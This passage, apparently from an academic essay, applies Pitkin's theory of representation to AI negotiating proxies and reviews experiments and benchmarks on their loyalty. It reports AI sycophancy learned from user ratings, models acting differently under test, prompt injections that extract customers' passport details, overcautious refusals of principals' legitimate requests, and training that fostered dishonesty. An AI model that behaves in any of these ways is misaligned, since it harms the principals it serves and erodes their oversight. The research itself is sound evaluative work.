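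*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* found that a change of framing shifted models' reports about their own states even though their functional state stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same input can produce different decisions and explanations on different runs, and that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. More encouragingly, Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and co-authors that found language models could describe complex internal processes behind their decisions.

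Much of this research uses single decisions or multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not apply to a long negotiation. Human solicitors also misdescribe their motives, sometimes unknowingly. But a solicitor, unlike an AI proxy, risks his career by lying to a client.

### Telling good work from bad

Sanctions guide conduct only if the principal can tell good work from bad. Suppose that careful bargaining costs a solicitor an amount c in time and effort, and that dismissal would cost him S. His client dismisses him with probability p after bad work and q after good work. The threat of dismissal makes care worthwhile for him only if

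(p − q) × S > c

Suppose dismissal costs the agent $5,000 (S) and taking care costs him $200 (c). If a client dismisses him after 30% of bad jobs and 10% of good ones, doing a good job reduces his expected loss by 0.2 × $5,000, or $1,000. That is more than $200, so he has a reason to take care. A client who cannot tell good jobs from bad will dismiss him equally often after either, so taking care does not reduce his expected loss, however severe the penalty.

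Alice may be in the second position if she doesn't read the transcript. She sees a van for $2,000 less than her limit and could easily be pleased with it. People in one experiment similarly did not notice that they had weaker proxies.

Sanctions based on appearances can also make conduct worse. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole model officials who must seek re-election and show that accountability can lead them to pander to public opinion. If a developer trains a proxy on customer ratings, the proxy might learn to give up the right to end a lease early in exchange for a lower rent, because customers notice only the rent. Something similar has already happened with a version of ChatGPT that, according to Arbel and colleagues, learned to please its users and ended up encouraging dangerous ideas and reinforcing paranoia.

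A truthful account from the proxy would give the principal the knowledge she lacks, but if she cannot judge the bargaining, she will struggle to check that account. Deliberative accountability is even harder for her, since she also has to know which questions to ask.

### Selecting a proxy in advance

If sanctions work badly, the principal could focus instead on choosing a well-disposed proxy. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, writes that selection is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. An AI proxy in a negotiation largely meets these conditions.

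*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) also suggests that selection can succeed where discipline fails. In its mathematical model, some politicians always make an effort and others are opportunists who may shirk. When incentives are hard to provide, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and selection matters more. But these voters observe how politicians perform before deciding whether to replace them, so selection still depends on someone being able to judge the work. When Andeweg and Thomassen asked Dutch members of parliament whether elections were mainly for judging past actions or future plans, 28% would not choose, and some explained that voters believe a politician's promises only if the politician has a good record.

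Mansbridge requires an agent to share the principal's goals and have a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. Given the research on explanations, a proxy's own assurances are weak evidence of either. A developer's published principles show its aims, but Arbel and colleagues stress that training may produce something else, comparing the model to a puppy that has learned not to urinate in the living room but sees nothing wrong with doing so in the bedroom.

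Past conduct is better evidence, and here AI proxies have an advantage over people. A tester could put the same model through thousands of simulated lease negotiations, knowing the landlord's lowest acceptable rent in each, and count how often the proxy gets close to that figure or reveals its own limit, which nobody can do with a solicitor. The results would hold only for that version of the model with those instructions, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The café owner would also have to trust the tester, since she could not judge the simulated negotiations any better than her own.

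It is harder to test whether a proxy's goals match the café owner's, because the proxy has no goals about her café until she briefs it. The landlord's proxy may be another copy of the same model with the opposite briefing. Voters in Mansbridge's model choose a politician for what the politician would do anyway, whereas the café owner is choosing something more like a professional, who adopts the goals of whoever hires him. She needs evidence that the proxy will keep pursuing her goals in situations her briefing doesn't cover.

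Some of Mansbridge's reasons for preferring selection don't clearly apply to AI. In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, she cites an experiment in which people who had been paid to solve puzzles later solved fewer without pay, and she warns that tight control can spoil the work of people who care about it. She also thinks negotiators need some privacy to show the other side that they understand its position. An AI proxy has no obvious morale to protect, and it can easily provide a full transcript, although finding someone who understands the transcript is harder.

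Mansbridge would keep a little monitoring in any case. She suggests that it can often wait until affected citizens discover wrongdoing and report it. In a private negotiation, the principal has the most reason to report wrongdoing but may not know about it. She also warns that even perfectly public-spirited representatives would tend to incapacitate the people they serve by encouraging them to leave everything to their representatives. A café owner who has left three lease renewals to a proxy may know less about leases when she has to choose a proxy for the fourth.

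## Representation as acting for another

The formalistic views cover a representative's appointment and later accountability, but not what the representative does in between, which is the subject of Pitkin's substantive view. In a later lecture, Pitkin still described the core of representation as making the absent present. On the substantive view, the absent person is present in what the representative does, so whether AgentX represented Alice when it bought a van for her depends on how it bargained.

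### The parts of the formula

Pitkin sums up this view as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Among other conditions, the representative must be the one who acts, and must use discretion and judgment. A courier who carries a café owner's signed lease to the landlord does not represent her in the negotiation, because the courier decides nothing about the lease.

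The represented person must also be capable of action and judgment, or at least others must be able to think of her that way, which is why her wishes matter. Pitkin assumes that a capable adult normally wants what is good for her. If a solicitor's idea of the café owner's interest clashes with what she says she wants, one of them has probably made a mistake, and the solicitor can't assume the mistake is hers.

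A representative and the person represented can both judge, so they may disagree. Pitkin accepts that conflict must be possible, but a representative must not be persistently at odds with the represented. When they do conflict, the representative has to explain why the represented person's wishes differ from her interest. Suppose the café owner wants a ten-year lease and her solicitor agrees to five. He could explain that a planned bypass will take away her passing trade in year six. He could not just say that the landlord was easier to deal with on a short lease, even if that was true.

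The representative's duty is therefore to the principal's interest, but he has to consider her wishes because they bear on it. Pitkin requires only that these wishes be "potentially there and potentially relevant", so he does not have to ask about them at every step. A wish is potentially there if the principal could form it, even if she has not yet. It is potentially relevant if it would change what the representative does, unless her own interest gives him a good reason to resist it.

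The café owner, for example, has no view about the loading bay until the landlord asks for it back. Her solicitor can settle the point without consulting her and still represent her, provided he would try to keep the bay if she rang to say she needed it. A solicitor who would ignore her call fails Pitkin's test even if she never rings. Both solicitors might have the same conversation with the landlord and produce the same lease, so a transcript may not show which of them was responsive. To tell them apart, one has to know what each would have done if she had objected.

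Some software for AI agents already works roughly like this. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a feature of the company's coding tool in which the agent shows its whole plan at the start. The user can edit and approve the plan, and can still intervene at any point while the agent carries it out. This keeps the user's wishes potentially relevant without requiring her to approve each action. It would work less well in a negotiation, where a proxy can accept a binding offer within seconds. A right to intervene does little for a café owner who is busy serving customers, unless the proxy waits for her before it commits.

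### Jones and the financial conference

Many writers have explained acting for someone as doing what that person would do. Pitkin argues that this explanation fails even for a single principal. It also fails for a large constituency, since nobody can bargain as if he were several hundred thousand people. She still finds it very tempting, because it is close to both the idea of making someone present and the descriptive view's idea of resemblance.

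Pitkin argues that acting for someone does not require imitating him. "Acting for another," she writes, "is not acting on the stage." She imagines that Jones, who has no head for figures, sends her to a financial conference to act for him. When the time comes to decide, she asks herself what Jones would do. He would throw up his hands in horror at the figures and then probably decide wrongly. Pitkin concludes that she is surely under no obligation to do that for him.

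If the representative should not imitate Jones, she can only do what he would want or what seems best for him. These are the two sides of the old dispute over whether representatives should follow a mandate or use independent judgment. Pitkin thinks the formula sets only outer limits and that many positions within them are defensible.

The example is a warning to developers, because language models are good at imitating people. A developer could train a proxy on the café owner's old emails until it haggled just as she does, even apologising before asking for a discount. On the descriptive view, this resemblance counts in the proxy's favour, even though the café owner may have wanted a proxy because she is bad at haggling.

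Knowing a principal's tastes is not enough either, because liking something does not mean wanting a second one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' belongings on an office marketplace, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The company remarked that the agent had stumbled onto an uncannily accurate model of his preferences, though a human probably would not have bought a second one. The agent's briefing had lasted less than ten minutes, and the experiment's rules did not let him correct it once trading had begun.

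### Tools and guardians

Pitkin's conditions set two limits on the concept of representation. At one limit, the representative has no discretion and becomes a tool through which the principal acts. Someone who speaks through a megaphone, for example, is speaking for herself, and the megaphone does not represent her. Yet theorists who want representatives to follow instructions strictly sometimes compare them to a megaphone or a mirror.

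At the other border, an agent looks after someone without treating that person's judgment as relevant. A guardian who sells a toddler's inherited house may be acting entirely in the child's interest, but does not owe her an explanation if she would rather keep the house. On Pitkin's account, the guardian is taking care of the child instead of representing her. Ordinary usage is less tidy, since lawyers do say that a guardian represents a child in court.

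Wissenburg (2013), in *Substantive Representation in a Post-Democratic Environment*, describes the borders of representation as two ends of a scale, running from a delegate who is a mere extension of the represented to a guardian who is as autonomous as possible. On Wissenburg's reading, Pitkin thinks that people take representation seriously only when the representative understands and respects the represented as someone with reason and moral capacities. Lyon, in *Acknowledging & Engaging Agency*, points out that at either extreme one party wholly controls the other and reduces it to an object. The represented controls the delegate in this way, as if using a megaphone, while the guardian controls the represented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin wants to safeguard the autonomy of both parties.

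AI proxies can fall anywhere between these borders, depending on how people build and instruct them. A program that accepts the first rent below $3,500 and rejects everything else is a tool, because the café owner made the decision when she set the figure. A language model is no longer a tool if it has to decide whether a rent cut of $200 a month is worth losing half the terrace. If the model agreed to close the café on Mondays because it calculated that she needed rest, and treated her protests as more signs of tiredness, it would be acting like a guardian.

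How often a proxy checks with its principal is a poor measure of its responsiveness, because it can ask about everything and still disregard her answers. A proxy that never asks can be responsive if the principal can interrupt it and it changes course when she does.

The distinction between representation and guardianship will matter more as models improve. A proxy that understands leases much better than the café owner will often be right when they disagree, which makes it easier to dismiss all her wishes as mistakes. But Jones was not a ward just because he was bad at figures. He could still say that he needed the money by spring, or that he would not do business with a particular bank.

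### Agents, trustees, deputies and lawyers

Pitkin compares the representative with several more familiar roles, including the agent. The word "agent" can mean someone who acts independently, as in "free agent", or someone who only follows orders, as in "a mere agent". "AI agent" has the same ambiguity. In computing, it usually means a program that can act with some independence, whereas an agent in law acts on another's behalf and under that person's control. Calling a program an agent therefore does not establish that it represents anybody.

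A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit and manages it under the terms of the trust. The beneficiary usually cannot give the trustee orders, and may be a small child, so a trustee can resemble Pitkin's guardian. Alice's AgentX would resemble a trustee if she put money in its wallet and told it to do whatever was best for her. But the money would still legally be Alice's, and she could take it back.

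Deputies stand in for the holder of an office. When a deputy mayor signs permits during the mayor's holiday, the deputy exercises the mayor's powers but should serve the city, not the mayor. Similarly, when a firm gives a purchasing manager's work to an AI proxy, the proxy's principal is the firm, even if the manager writes its instructions. If the manager wants to favour an old friend among the suppliers, the proxy should give that wish no weight.

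A lawyer who negotiates for a client is the closest match. The client is a capable adult who lacks a skill, and the lawyer uses discretion in bargaining. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer must explain matters well enough for the client to decide.

Pitkin concludes that a political representative, who acts for a whole group, is not an agent, trustee, deputy or commissioner. An essay on Mises Wire, a libertarian site, uses that conclusion to argue that the familiar private kinds of representation do not apply to politics. Those private kinds fit a proxy with a single principal much better.

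*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news article from 19 October, reports that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. It cites the Financial Times, whose two sources with knowledge of the matter said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), a French article published the same day, describes the aim as learning how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, so the Swedish account rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. It does not include what the law firms advised.

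Concern for the other side has no obvious place in Pitkin's formula, which mentions only the interest of the represented. It can limit what a representative may do, as when professional rules forbid a lawyer to lie to an opponent. It can also serve the principal's own interest. The café owner will need her landlord to repair the roof for the next ten years, so she may gain from a deal that he does not resent. But a proxy that accepts a higher rent simply because the landlord seems to deserve it, without any sign that the owner would agree, is acting partly for the landlord.

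Colliander also reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with human intermediaries, who are bound by rules. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The test of understanding would be closer to the substantive view, since a proxy can hardly serve an interest it has misunderstood. Even a proxy that met both requirements might fail to change course when its client objected.

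### Whether an AI acts and judges

All these comparisons assume that a proxy does something of its own. A sceptic would say that the proxy's apparent discretion is only the combined effect of the developer's training, the principal's instructions and some randomness. In support, the sceptic can cite US law, which already treats programs as instruments, and Dai's doubts about whether models control their actions.

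The sceptic can also point out that proxies sometimes lose track of whom they are acting for. In one *Project Deal* negotiation, over a free day out with a colleague's dog, an agent explained its late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human chatting online and had not fully grasped that it was an AI agent. If so, it was acting in what Pitkin would call the stage sense. Human representatives may misjudge a client's interest, but they do not usually forget that they are representatives.

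An AI proxy could meet Pitkin's conditions for acting for another, since they concern how a representative decides and how it treats the represented, and do not mention consciousness. A proxy does settle matters that its principal has left open. In *Project Deal*, one participant told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose nineteen ping-pong balls. But a random number generator could also have picked a present, so making a choice is weak evidence of judgment.

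Choices that changed with the reasons the proxy was given would be better evidence of judgment. If the lease proxy is told that the terrace brings in a third of the café's summer takings, it should become willing to accept a higher rent to keep it. If it then learns that roadworks will close the terrace for two years, it should become more willing to trade the terrace away. It should make these adjustments without a rule for either situation, and it should ignore remarks that don't affect the café owner's interest, such as the landlord's praise for her coffee. A program that chose at random or applied a fixed limit would not respond in this way.

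The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists organizations, movements and state agencies among the parties that can represent someone. A trade union can therefore represent a worker, although the union has no mind apart from its members. This shows that a representative need not be a single human being, but it only slightly supports the case that an AI can represent someone, because people do the judging inside a union.

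Wissenburg's reading of Pitkin raises a harder problem, because it requires the representative to respect the represented, and a program may not respect anyone. One could reply that if a solicitor privately thinks the café owner a fool but takes her calls, listens to her objections and revises his offers accordingly, few people would say he failed to represent her. His contempt matters mainly because it might make him careless when she isn't looking. If so, it matters more that a proxy reliably treats her as someone whose judgment counts than that it feels respect.

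The sceptic's view also implies that the café owner gave up the loading bay herself, because it treats the proxy as only an instrument. She would reasonably say that she never decided to do so. It seems more accurate to say that the proxy decided, in the limited sense that the formula requires, and that she is legally bound by the result. The amount of judgment involved can vary between proxies, and even between two negotiations by the same proxy.

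### Shaping the wishes it answers to

Responsiveness seems to require that the principal's wishes exist before the proxy responds to them. Pitkin writes that the represented must be "somehow logically prior" to the representative. Theorists known as constructivists reject this and argue that representatives help to create the interests, preferences and even the identities of the people they speak for.

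Michael Saward, one of the most influential of them, criticises Pitkin's book in *The representative claim* for restricting how later writers thought about representation. He proposes to study representation as the making of claims. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* illustrates the elements of such a claim with a party for the elderly. The party is the maker of the claim and also its subject, because it presents itself as standing for "the elderly". Voters are the audience. In Saward's terms, the object is "the elderly" as the party depicts them, and the referent is actual elderly people, however anyone depicts them. The party may depict them as united by an interest in pensions when many of them had never thought of themselves that way.

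Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, analyses a problem for researchers, who expect representatives to respond to people's preferences but find that those preferences depend on context. Fossen concludes that if politicians shape what voters want, voters' wants cannot be an independent benchmark for judging politicians.

The objection applies readily to an AI proxy that interviews its principal. In *Project Deal*, Claude asked each participant what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and the answers went into the instructions for that person's agent. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Claude called the request creative and asked how dramatic the cowboy should be, and Rowan said really dramatic. The result was harmless, but Rowan gave that second instruction only because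 Claude asked.

An interview about a lease could do more damage. If the proxy first asks how much the café owner can afford each month, she may start to think of the renewal as a matter of rent. A first question about what would happen if she had to move might lead her to put a long lease above everything else. Suppose the proxy asks about rent and gets her a two-year lease at a low rent, and she is delighted. It has represented her well, judged by her wishes, but its question helped to form those wishes.

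Fossen replies that constructivists conflate two senses of "represent". A lawyer represents her client before the court, which is a relation between two parties. In her closing statement, she also represents him *as* an innocent bystander, which adds a third element, the way she portrays him. The portrayal can be her own construction even though the client existed before it. Actions can also portray someone implicitly. By cross-examining a witness, the lawyer portrays her client as having an interest in showing the witness is unreliable. Likewise, a proxy that gives up the loading bay for a small discount portrays the café owner as someone who cares little about deliveries, and she can object that this is not who she is.

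Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a book-trading experiment, measured how far such portraits differed from the people they depicted. Participants ranked ten books, and agents that had chatted with them for five minutes ranked the same books on their behalf. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. A participant can still look at the agent's ranking and say that it misrepresents her preferences, even if, as a constructivist could argue, asking her to rank the books also shapes those preferences.

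The second part of Fossen's reply disputes Disch's view that responsiveness, for Pitkin, means influence may run only from the represented to the representative. Fossen thinks Pitkin was describing who owes justification to whom. The represented can demand that a representative justify her actions by their interests, but they owe her no such justification. This allows each to influence the other. Fossen imagines a self-conscious king who sees a majestic portrait of himself, adjusts his posture and becomes majestic. Similarly, a café owner could read her proxy's description of her as a tenant with other options and start looking at other premises.

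On this account, the interview is acceptable if the proxy can justify its questions by her interest and she can contest the resulting portrait. A good solicitor also creates wishes when he asks where the delivery vans will stop, and she is better off for it. But if a developer rewarded proxies for meeting their principals' targets, and they learned to ask questions that produced modest targets, her proxy could not justify those questions by her interest.

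Other theorists have reached similar conclusions. *Representation as claims-making* (2010) compares Pitkin with Saward and argues that Saward's framework needs a notion of responsiveness restored to it. Disch's standard is reflexivity, the degree to which a political system invites objections from the represented and takes them into account, and Fossen considers this very close to what Pitkin meant. Reflexivity requires something extra of an AI proxy, which may fall short if it is open to the café owner's objections but never gives her an occasion to raise them.

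Fossen's reply saves the concept, but it does not help the café owner notice that someone has shaped her wishes. If the interview has led her to think mainly about rent, she may never object to the short lease. Fossen doubts that Pitkin made representation depend on the mere absence of objections, and thinks she made it depend on the representative's attitude to actual or possible objections. A developer therefore cannot prove that its proxy represents people by pointing to satisfied customers. It could at least have the proxy show the café owner her brief before bargaining starts, with the points she volunteered marked separately from those the proxy suggested.

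## Experiments on whether AI proxies serve and heed their principals

The substantive view requires a proxy to act in the principal's interest and to be responsive to her, and researchers need different experiments to test each condition. To test whether a proxy serves the principal's interest, a researcher needs to know what each possible deal is worth to her. To test responsiveness, the researcher has to let the principal object or change her mind and see whether the proxy adjusts what it does. Most experiments so far have focused on interest, which is easier to measure.

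### Bargaining for a known payoff

A researcher who invents a principal can know its interest for certain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over the quantity q and total payment T in a supply contract. The buyer knows how strong demand is, and the seller doesn't. The instructions gave the models the profit formulas, the possible levels of demand and the cost of delay, but no advice about what to offer. Because the principal's interest in this game is profit, a proxy cannot misunderstand it and can fail only by pursuing it badly.

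Liang and Xu compared the models with the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which describes how two fully rational bargainers would behave. Each side plays its best reply to the other's strategy, given its beliefs about what it cannot see, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers arrive.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another 9,840 times. They reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations and, before the penalty for delay, achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and each extra round made a deal worth less. If the value fell by 10% per round, for example, a contract worth $100,000 in the first round would be worth $81,000 in the third. In the experiment, delay cost 21% to 34% of the possible joint profit. Liang and Xu treat this penalty as a stress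 test, and it probably overstates the problem for programs that can exchange three offers in a minute.

The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. A proxy that accepts a loss has failed its principal, who would have been better off with no deal. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weak models have software check the profit on every contract before it becomes binding.

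A high joint profit does not show that a proxy served its own principal, because the other side may have taken most of it. When both sides used models from the same company, the buyer's average share of the profit was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' strongest models bargained with each other, the Qwen model, though highly capable in general, got only 27% as a seller. A stronger model from the same company could still help. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9%, while a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

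These results concern interest only. The invented principals have no wishes apart from profit and no way to object.

### Real goods and weaker proxies

Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, used real people as principals. Sixty-nine employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings, and each had $100 to spend. Claude briefly interviewed each employee before the agents began trading on Slack. Software picked agents at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once bargaining began, the agents did not consult their principals or seek their approval. Anthropic stresses that it would not deploy agents this way in the real world.

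The company ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every proxy used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people later exchanged the goods. People learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after answering a survey. In the real market, the proxies made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, totaling just over $4,000.

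The stronger model served its principals better by most objective measures. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. In an analysis of all 782 deals, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. One buyer's proxy paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

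Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences between the employees cannot explain the advantage. The price estimates are less certain because the deals were not random. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 comes from that skill rather than from haggling, although the seller benefits either way. Opus also seemed 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but that difference could be due to chance.

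Unless a principal wanted the deal, a good price doesn't show that her proxy served her. The proxy that bought the duplicate snowboard might have negotiated very well, and the purchase would then count as a success if judged by price alone.

### Whether principals notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed the participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku.

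This nearly identical score is a poor measure of how well a proxy served its own side, because a proxy that got its principal a very good deal would have moved the score away from 4. An average can also hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. On a separate, more relevant question about satisfaction, people rated deals by Opus 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

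The participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's set and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus's set for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The ranking is therefore compatible with either no preference or a moderate preference for the stronger model. The sets also contained different goods, so someone who chose Haiku's may have cared more about getting a particular lamp than about saving $5.

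Anthropic concludes that people with weaker proxies may not realise they are worse off. The satisfaction ratings support this, although a sample this small could miss a real difference. The ratings also suggest that satisfaction is weak evidence that a proxy serves its principal's interests. It is even weaker evidence of responsiveness, because nobody in Project Deal could object while the proxies were bargaining. Even so, most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

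### Secrets and manipulation

A proxy can weaken its principal's position before it agrees on a price, for example by revealing how much she would pay. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a principal loses from such a disclosure. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios, such as a disputed hospital bill or the return of a deposit. In each, a language model bargains for a simulated principal against an opponent whose concessions follow a script. If the model reveals its principal's limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions.

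Let r be the principal's limit, v the value of the deal to her, and v* the best value that a faithful proxy could have reached. Liu scores each deal as

(v − r) / (v* − r)

Suppose a tenant would settle for $400 of her deposit but could get as much as $600. A proxy that recovers $540 scores 0.7, and one that recovers $400 scores 0. Liu's simple program, which bargained carefully, averaged 0.70. Adding one sentence that stated the least its principal would accept, with no other change to its strategy, reduced the average to 0.

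Liu then inserted a similar sentence into the first messages of two small language models. In scenarios where the model had originally kept the limit secret and both versions ended in a deal, the score fell by about 0.3. Real opponents might do less damage, because current language models often fail to exploit a limit even when they know it, whereas Liu's scripted opponent always does.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and leaks were common. Depending on the model, the models revealed their client's limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios. All but one revealed the limit more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. In one dispute over an internet bill, for example, the company had offered a credit of $140. The model asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint if its client got less than $145, and the two sides settled at $145.

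An opponent can also infer a secret that the proxy never states. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, therefore had a second language model read each reply and try to reconstruct the principal's private facts. A judge, also a language model, scored how fully the reply gave away each fact, from 0 to 1. If sᵢ is that score for fact i, and wᵢ is its importance from 1 to 3, the leakage is

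L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The café owner's secrets might be the highest rent she would pay (importance 3), the date by which she needs a new lease (2) and her plans for the terrace (1). A reply that reveals only the highest rent has a leakage of 3/6, or 50%.

Average leakage was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19% for GPT-5.5, which disclosed a user's budget in one rental negotiation. Three small open-weight models leaked between 37% and 58%. Human raters' judgments of leakage correlated well with the judge's, at 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

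The same benchmark tests whether an outsider can distort a proxy's decisions. A model has to choose between options, such as investments, after reading genuine evidence mixed with manipulative material like invented endorsements and false urgency. The genuine evidence supports one option, which Claude Opus 4.8 chose 88% of the time, GPT-5.5 84%, and the small models only 52% to 59%. The scores are a slightly imperfect measure of susceptibility to manipulation, because a model can also choose wrongly by reasoning badly about the genuine evidence.

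Cruder attacks worked on many of the models Liu tested. Some of the opponent's messages contained a prompt injection, such as a fake compliance check requiring the customer's passport number and home address. Models followed these instructions in 5% to 57% of the scenarios that contained them. Breaches of duty were 16 percentage points more common than with a cooperative opponent. False urgency made almost no difference.

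### Training a proxy to be loyal

Huang and colleagues trained their three small models to leak less. A model wrote several replies to the same message, and a simulated opponent tried to extract the principal's secrets from each one. The judge scored how far each reply advanced the principal's task (U) and how much it leaked (L). The reward was U − 0.5L, and training made replies with above-average rewards more likely. For the tests of manipulation, the reward depended on choosing the right option and giving reasons that the genuine evidence supported.

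| Model | Average leakage | Right decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 37% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 6% | 71% |
| Marin-8B before training | 57% | 52% |
| Marin-8B after training | 13% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 19% | 66% |

The trained models also did slightly better at the principal's task, so they had not learned to protect secrets just by saying nothing useful. They kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage against an opponent model not used in training. Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics instead produced no such gain in loyalty. The main limitation is that Huang and colleagues scored single replies rather than whole negotiations, so their results show that training can protect a secret but not how much it would improve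 the final deal.

A proxy could also avoid leaks by refusing nearly everything, including what its principal asks for. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, used PrincipalBench to test for both leaks and excessive refusals. In one test, an opponent presses a car seller's proxy for the lowest price she would take. In another, the seller asks for a summary of her own notes, and the proxy fails if it treats them as confidential from her. Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always because they refused a legitimate request.

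Li and Shi tried to fix both the leaks and the refusals with loyalty rules in the models' instructions and with several kinds of training. No method made both rare in the same model, and they concluded that the trade-off is structural. They saw a parallel in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that training the previous version in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour. The new version, trained without this, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

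Huang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on a fixed trade-off. On PrincipalBench, their training reduced Qwen3-4B's leaks from 12.0% to 10.2% of runs and its failures to do what it should from 41.7% to 11.1%. But a Llama model that Li and Shi had trained leaked in only 6.5% of runs and failed to do what it should in 13.9%, so neither model was better on both counts. So training can improve a poor proxy in both respects, though a trade-off may remain among the better ones. Huang and colleagues also checked whether their models had started lying to protect secrets. At most 3.1% of replies contained false or misleading statements, which were about as common before training as after.

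Both benchmarks used language models as opponents. Li and Shi warn that a human opponent could build rapport or apply kinds of pressure that the simulated opponents do not.

### How much a briefing changes

A principal first influences her proxy by briefing it. In Project Deal, some employees asked for friendly bargaining, and one told his proxy to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic used Claude to identify the aggressive instructions and compared the results of proxies with and without them. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

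The proxies may still have followed their briefings. Rowan's proxy, for example, kept up the cowboy act while it bargained. A proxy can be responsive without getting a better price, because the price also depends on the other side. An employee who wanted his colleagues to think him "nice and not a haggler" could have got what he wanted from a friendly proxy even if it saved him no money.

In other research, the briefing mattered more. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and had different people write the instructions. Liang and Xu report that the differences between those people carried over into the delegated results and were even amplified. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with its own finding, since Imas and co-authors found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents performed. The two findings could both be right,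 because Anthropic looked at one feature of the instructions, and people also differ in how clearly they explain what they want.

Imas and co-authors' result is not straightforwardly good news about responsiveness. Suppose two café owners want the same low rent, but one gets a worse lease because she is less practised at writing instructions. Their proxies have then acted differently for a reason unrelated to what the owners wanted.

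In the supply-chain experiment, Liang and Xu gave each proxy a number for how patient to be, and both sides knew the numbers. Among the factors that the experiment varied, these numbers explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the profit. A firm can give its proxy a level of patience different from its own, and choosing the level well increased the firm's profit. The best level depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. An impatient firm may therefore do better with a proxy that does not bargain as the firm would. The effect might be smaller in an ordinary negotiation, where the other side cannot see the number.

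A short briefing can also leave out most of what the principal wants. Anthropic examined this in Project Swap, a more controlled sequel to Project Deal published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and, after a short chat with Claude, sent a proxy to trade it for one they would enjoy. When ranking ten books, a typical proxy put 61% of the pairs, or about 27 of 45, in the same order as its principal did, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

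Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the proxies lacked information about the participants, not because they traded badly. A proxy that misjudges its principal's taste can bargain well for a book she doesn't want to read. The company then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected a proxy's negotiating results more than the instructions did, but no model can act on a preference that its principal never mentioned and it cannot infer.

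### Asking first and changing course

Liu's benchmark comes closest to testing responsiveness during bargaining, because the simulated principal can answer questions and change her limit. Her instructions set two thresholds. For the café owner, the proxy might be allowed to accept any rent up to $3,200, but have to ask her about anything between $3,200 and $3,500 and refuse anything higher. In some scenarios, it also needs her consent before sharing certain documents. Each question to the principal uses one of at most ten turns.

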